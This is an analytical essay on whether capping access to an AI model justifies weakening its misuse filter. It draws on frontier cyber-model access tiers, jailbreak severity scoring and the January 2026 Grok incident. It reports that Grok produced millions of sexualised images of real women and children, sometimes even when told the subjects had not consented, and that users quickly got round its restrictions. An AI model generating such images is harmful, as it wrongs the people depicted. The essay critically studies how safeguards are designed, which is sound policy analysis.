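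The broad programme would also help 20 times as many defenders, and the narrow one would leave out those with the fewest resources. Anthropic accepted much of this argument. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools, but said nobody had yet developed safeguards good enough for general release.

Part of the disagreement is about what defenders lack. By June, Anthropic believed that verifying and fixing vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the main bottleneck. If so, giving thousands more people a tool for finding flaws would add less protection than one might expect from their number. But many Glasswing partners also used Mythos to write fixes, and a small organisation without access has to write fixes without its help.

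The US government soon narrowed OpenAI's choices. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. Glasswing had started with a larger group. OpenAI said that such an approval process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one with no law or oversight to guide them.

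OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes have since become more alike. Both now have a broad tier for defensive work and a much narrower one for offensive testing, and neither admits individuals to the narrow tier through its normal application process. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a few organisations, as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

Anthropic and OpenAI have swapped positions on independent researchers, who can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos with some of its blocks lifted, while OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone outside Daybreak Red. Defense Access still blocked 46 of the 50 attacks in Anthropic's test, so Anthropic's programme is not more permissive overall. Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other models and remove the safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report cited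 in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

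## The argument that a usage cap justifies a weaker filter

A provider that admits only a small group may want to relax its filter so that those people run into fewer blocks. The simplest defence of that choice has five premises:

1. What has to stay acceptable is the total harm over a period.
2. Total harm is proportional to the number of harmful attempts that succeed.
3. The cap cuts harmful attempts by at least the factor by which the miss rate rises.
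4. The weaker filter does not attract more misuse.
5. The provider can estimate these quantities in advance.

If all five hold, total harm does not rise, and a provider whose earlier total was acceptable can weaken its filter. The arithmetic is:

**new total / old total = (new attempts / old attempts) × (new miss rate / old miss rate)**

In the illustrative service used earlier, if a cap cut harmful attempts from 20,000 to 200 a month, harmful outputs would fall from 200 to 10 a month even if the filter's miss rate rose from 1% to 5%.

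### Totals and single wrongs

No filter is perfect, so any large service will deliver some harmful outputs. If a single harmful output made a service unacceptable, nobody could run an open chatbot. Counting harm also lets a provider compare measures as different as a filter and a waiting list, and for many kinds of misuse a lower total means fewer victims.

The case of Grok in January 2026 shows a problem with this reasoning. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking the account to undress women and children in real photographs, and the results appeared publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, count more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.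 They also cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

Two other estimates cover shorter periods or smaller samples. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for 24 hours. AI Forensics analysed about 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

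| Estimate by | What it counts | Share of images | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 3 million in eleven days |
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total given |

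The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes images that Grok made from text alone. CCDH extrapolated its figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 such images in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

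On 8 January, X restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that X had first offered the feature free with daily limits. Grok's separate app still required no subscription. Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple workarounds within hours.

The number of images on X fell significantly. But even if the restriction had removed 95% of them, the rate Oh reported would have dropped only to about 335 an hour. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

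The British government rejected the restriction. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called it insulting to victims and said that X was "monetising abuse" (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). She announced that an offence of creating or requesting intimate images without consent would come into force that week. The government also planned to ban companies from supplying tools designed to make such images. Kendall objected more to X still offering the images to anyone who paid than to how many remained.

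On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The block covered paying subscribers too, and X kept the subscription requirement as an "extra layer of protection" (Channels TV, 2026). AJ Bell's *UK welcomes new Grok restrictions after outcry over deepfakes* reports that Kendall welcomed the restrictions.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A cap reduces the number of images, but it changes the share only if paying users ask for different things, so the drop suggests that X had already changed the safeguards.

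The government may have reacted this way because some outputs are wrong individually. A sexualised image of a child wrongs that child whether it is the only one or one of 23,000. Making one such image is a crime, and a fall in the monthly total is no defence. A lower total also doesn't help someone whose harasser still has access. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users.

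This view cannot require a perfect filter, or it would prohibit every image generator. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that British law requires platforms to take "proportionate measures" against illegal content. A provider that tries to block every such request and sometimes fails is in a different position from one that leaves the feature open to subscribers. The provider therefore owes a reasonable effort on each request for outputs of this kind, and having fewer users does not exempt it. The first premise remains plausible for outputs such as exploit code, which wrongs no one when an authorised tester uses it.

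X did not claim that the paywall justified a weaker filter. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* reports that Jonathan Lewis, X's UK managing director, defended the paywall after the editing block as a way to link the feature to identifiable subscribers who can be held accountable. The domestic-abuse charity Refuge accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce volume and make offenders easier to trace, but called traceability little comfort when so few cases end in conviction. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods.

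Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had not yet reached a provisional finding. The investigation did not cover the separate Grok service because of a gap in the law, but Ofcom persuaded the developer to block images of real people in revealing attire there as well. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

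### When one success exceeds the whole budget

For spam or petty fraud, it is reasonable to treat harm as roughly proportional to the number of successful attempts. Some harmful outputs do more damage than others, but the average damage per output becomes stable over hundreds of cases.

Suppose that a provider will accept $10 million of expected harm a year from one kind of attack, and that a single successful attack would do $10 billion of damage (both figures are invented). One success would do as much harm as the provider accepts over a thousand years. Even one success is therefore too many, and the provider must keep the chance of one to 0.1% a year.

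In theory, a tighter cap can still offset a weaker filter after this change, because when the chance is that small, it is almost exactly proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the miss rate. A thousand attempts a year at a miss rate of one in a million carry the same 0.1% risk as ten attempts at a miss rate of one in 10,000.

The provider is more likely to be able to correct a mistake in the fraud filter than in the filter against the $10 billion attack. If the fraud filter is ten times worse than expected, the illustrative service will produce about 2,000 harmful outputs a month instead of 200. The provider has a good chance of noticing and can tighten the filter. If the filter against the attack is ten times worse than expected, the provider may not find out until the attack happens. A provider facing harm of this size would need a wide safety margin before it gave up any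 protection in return for a cap.

Harm is not proportional to the number of harmful outputs when someone must combine many of them to cause it. In the earlier example of a ten-output task, about 25 of 1,000 misusers succeeded with 50 tries each and a miss rate of 10%. If the provider halved the number of misusers but let the miss rate double to 20%, about 280 of the remaining 500 would complete the task. The harm would be about 11 times as large, even though the total number of harmful outputs would stay the same.

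### Whom the cap keeps out

A usage cap can cut harmful attempts by a very large factor, while weakening a filter can raise the miss rate to at most 100%. If a filter misses 20% of harmful attempts, removing it raises the miss rate fivefold, so a cap that cuts attempts fivefold would compensate. If the filter misses 0.01%, the cap would have to cut attempts 10,000-fold. The argument therefore works more easily for a weak filter than for a strong one.

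However, these factors refer to harmful attempts, and the provider controls only the number of users. The table starts from the open service, which has a million users, 1,000 misusers and 200 harmful outputs a month. The provider then admits only 10,000 of those million users.

| Illustrative share of misusers who get in | Harmful attempts a month | Harmful outputs, 1% miss rate | Harmful outputs, 5% miss rate | Harmful outputs, no safeguards |
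|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

In the last row, the cap excludes 990,000 people, all of them harmless, so it doesn't change the risk to the public if the original filter stays in place. Switching to the weaker filter results in five times as many harmful outputs, even though the service has only a hundredth of its former users.

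A real cap is unlikely to do quite that badly, but a price can come close. A subscription costs a few dollars a month, which deters the idly curious more than someone with a victim in mind. St. Clair's account is one person's experience and does not show what share of the abuse came from subscribers, but it fits what we would expect if the paywall removed mostly casual users. Extra accounts make the problem worse, because a banned or excluded person who buys another account counts as a new user.

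The usual answer is vetting, but a provider can also test the third premise by imposing the cap before changing the filter. If flagged harmful requests fall from 20,000 a month to 200, the provider has some evidence that the cap excludes misusers. If they fall only to 10,000, it knows not to loosen the filter, and nobody has been exposed to the weaker version. The count misses harmful requests that look harmless, so the test works better for openly abusive requests than for harmful tasks split into innocuous parts.

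### How misusers respond to a weaker filter

A weaker filter could reduce the number of harmful attempts, because people whose requests succeed have no reason to retry. Suppose each misuser wants one answer and will try up to 20 times. At a 1% miss rate with random failures, about 182 of the open service's 1,000 misusers get the answer. If the provider admits ten of them and removes the safeguards, all ten get it on the first try. The number of people with a harmful answer falls from about 182 to 10, whereas the basic formula predicted no change.

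The argument holds only if each user wants a single answer and the set of users stays the same. Someone making abusive images may make more once the first succeeds, and a service that becomes known for permitting something will attract people who want it. For example, Zhipu's staff left Claude Fable 5 for models whose cyber safeguards they judged weaker.

Demand can grow quickly, as it did for Grok. Interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and there were 14 times as many Grok images in the following nine days as in the previous nine. That count covers all images, so sexualised ones may have grown faster or slower. If a cap initially cuts harmful attempts 100-fold but the filter's miss rate rises fivefold, attempts can then grow 20-fold before more harmful outputs get through than at the start. Growth like Grok's would take up most of that margin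 in little more than a week.

Fixing the number of users and the requests each can make limits this growth. A paywall does not limit the number of users, because anyone who pays can join and the provider earns more when more people do. Even with a fixed number of places, the share of applicants who intend misuse can rise once people learn what the service permits. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible when the provider chooses the users before it loosens the filter and checks anyone it admits later.

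### Too few events to measure

A provider that already runs an open service can count flagged requests, have testers attack both versions of the filter, and use the results to predict the misuse risk of the capped service. Clymer and colleagues base their whole safety case on such estimates, and their hypothetical developer does not release a model if the estimated risk exceeds its threshold.

Errors in estimating the cap's effect on harmful attempts and the weaker filter's miss rate multiply, so together they can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the provider expects the cap to cut harmful attempts 100-fold and the miss rate to rise fivefold, which would reduce total harm 20-fold. If each estimate is too optimistic by a factor of five, attempts fall only 20-fold while the miss rate rises 25-fold, and total harm increases by a quarter.

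A small trial release can't settle the matter, because the cap that limits harm also limits how much the provider can learn. Suppose that 10,000 people use a new model for a month and the provider finds no harmful outputs. Even if the provider could detect every harmful output, that result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three a month. An open service with 100 times as many similar users could then average up to 300 a month, which is more than the 200 the provider started with.

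A longer trial solves this problem for common harms. Six clean months would bring the upper limit for the open service down to 50 a month. No trial is long enough for the $10 billion attack, because the provider would need about 3,000 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1% a year.

Small releases are better for learning what kinds of misuse occur than for measuring how often rare misuse occurs. OpenAI, for instance, found that GPT-3's early users wanted spam for medical products. To estimate the rate of rare misuse, the provider has to rely on red-teaming and models, and it can then use the pessimistic end of each estimate. In the example, it would assume only a 20-fold cut in attempts and would not let the worst plausible miss rate rise by more than 20-fold. Often this would still allow the provider to loosen the filter somewhat, but much less than the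 central estimates suggest.

### What legitimate users lose

The argument so far is only about harm, which a provider could eliminate by closing the service. To compare a cap with a strict filter, we also need to consider how much each hinders legitimate users.

Suppose a million people send 100 requests a month each, nearly all of them legitimate, and a strict filter wrongly blocks 5%. Users lose 5 million requests. If the provider instead admits 10,000 people and turns off the filter, the other 990,000 lose all of theirs, or 99 million. The cap costs about 20 times as much as the filter, even though 5% is a very high false-positive rate. (All these figures are illustrative.)

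If the people admitted are ordinary users, they gain little from the change. The strict filter would have blocked 50,000 of their million requests. To restore those, the provider has given up about 94 million successful requests from everyone else, or nearly 1,900 for each one restored.

If the 10,000 are security testers and the filter would have blocked 80% of their requests, the cap restores 800,000 requests instead of 50,000. If everyone else still loses access, each restored request would have to be worth about 118 times as much as an ordinary one to make up for that loss. That is conceivable for a request that prevents a serious attack, but not for most professional work.

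A provider can avoid most of this loss by capping only the less filtered version and leaving the ordinary version open to everyone. Nobody then loses access, and the testers regain their 800,000 requests. The access tiers for cybersecurity work this way. Anthropic wrote that whether high-risk tasks such as exploit development are legitimate work or an attack depends on who is doing them and with what authorisation. It expected Fable 5 to block these tasks until Anthropic had better controls for limiting access to known good actors.

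A cap with a weaker filter is therefore worthwhile mainly when the people admitted need what the filter blocks. The exception is when the provider has to limit the number of users anyway, perhaps because it is short of computing power, so the safety decision isn't the reason people are excluded. Even then, ordinary users have little to gain from a weaker filter.

### Setting the acceptable level

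All of this assumes that someone has decided how much harm is acceptable. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer decides by converting a qualitative level in its own safety policy, such as "high" risk, into a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. The developer earns the revenue from the service while most of the harm falls on other people, so it has a reason to choose a high number.

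Governments can set the level instead, though often only after the event. X decided on 8 January that a paywall was a sufficient response, and the British government disagreed within a day. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which gives a provider some reason to consider harm to outsiders.

Leaving each provider to set its own total also allows many small providers to do more harm together than one large provider serving the same number of people. In the basic example, an unfiltered service with 10,000 users did no more harm than a filtered one with a million. If 100 small providers each relied on that result, they would also serve a million people but would produce 20,000 harmful outputs, even though none would exceed the large service's total. A limit per unit of use, like aviation's limit per flight hour, avoids this problem.

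How much a cap helps also depends on whether the concern is expected harm or the worst case. If its safeguards failed completely, the illustrative open service would produce 20,000 harmful outputs a month. The capped service would produce 200, provided the cap actually held harmful attempts to that number. When harm accumulates with each output, a cap limits the worst case, which a filter cannot do, so someone who fears a sudden filter failure has good reason to value the cap. For the $10 billion attack, the worst case is one success on either service, and a cap can only make that less likely.

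Like the uplift model, Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks counts only the risk added beyond a baseline of existing tools, so a score can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored as severe, but one that let a model find it today would score zero because every security scanner already detects it.

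Counted this way, a filter loses value when people can download an open-weight model that gives the same help. Blocking a request then does little to stop them, so a provider can loosen its filter without adding much risk. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for software vulnerabilities that many widely available models can find, where it thinks defenders gain from letting its own model find them too.

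Including other companies' hosted models in the baseline is harder to justify. Two providers could each remove a filter on the grounds that the other's model already gave the same help, and the public would be worse off than if both had kept theirs. A provider can also make its hosted model stricter later, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It makes sense to include downloadable models in the baseline and to count hosted ones only with caution.

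Tools that are available may still be hard to use, so a provider that claims a high baseline should show that people really use the alternatives. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before January 2026, and Grok made almost nothing new possible. Yet by Oh's count, it produced about 85 times as many such images per hour as the average for the five other leading sites. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

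### Changing the cap and the filter in the right order

A filter that is acceptable for a small group of users may not be acceptable for a large one, so a provider that plans to open its service to everyone has to strengthen the filter before lifting the cap. In the illustrative case, the capped service has a 5% miss rate and produces 10 harmful outputs a month. Suppose it would take two weeks to build a filter with a 1% miss rate. The service would produce about 5 harmful outputs in that time if the provider kept the cap, but about 470 if it lifted the cap immediately, and restoring the cap later would not undo those outputs.

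The stronger filter also needs testing against the kinds of users a public launch will bring. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after release as the pool of adversaries grows. A filter tested on 10,000 vetted professionals has faced few determined attackers, and someone may have found a jailbreak during the trial and saved it for the launch. The provider can reduce these risks by paying outsiders to attack the new filter while the cap is still in place, then admitting users in stages. Expanding from 10,000 to 100,000 users first would give the provider ten times as many events to learn from, with only a tenth of the exposure of a full release to a million.

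In an emergency, it makes sense to impose the cap first and then repair the filter, because a company can restrict access within hours, while a better filter may take days or weeks. X's actions in January roughly followed that sequence, so the most favourable reading of its paywall is that it was a stopgap. It was a poor one, because it was easy to get around and at first let paying subscribers keep making the images.
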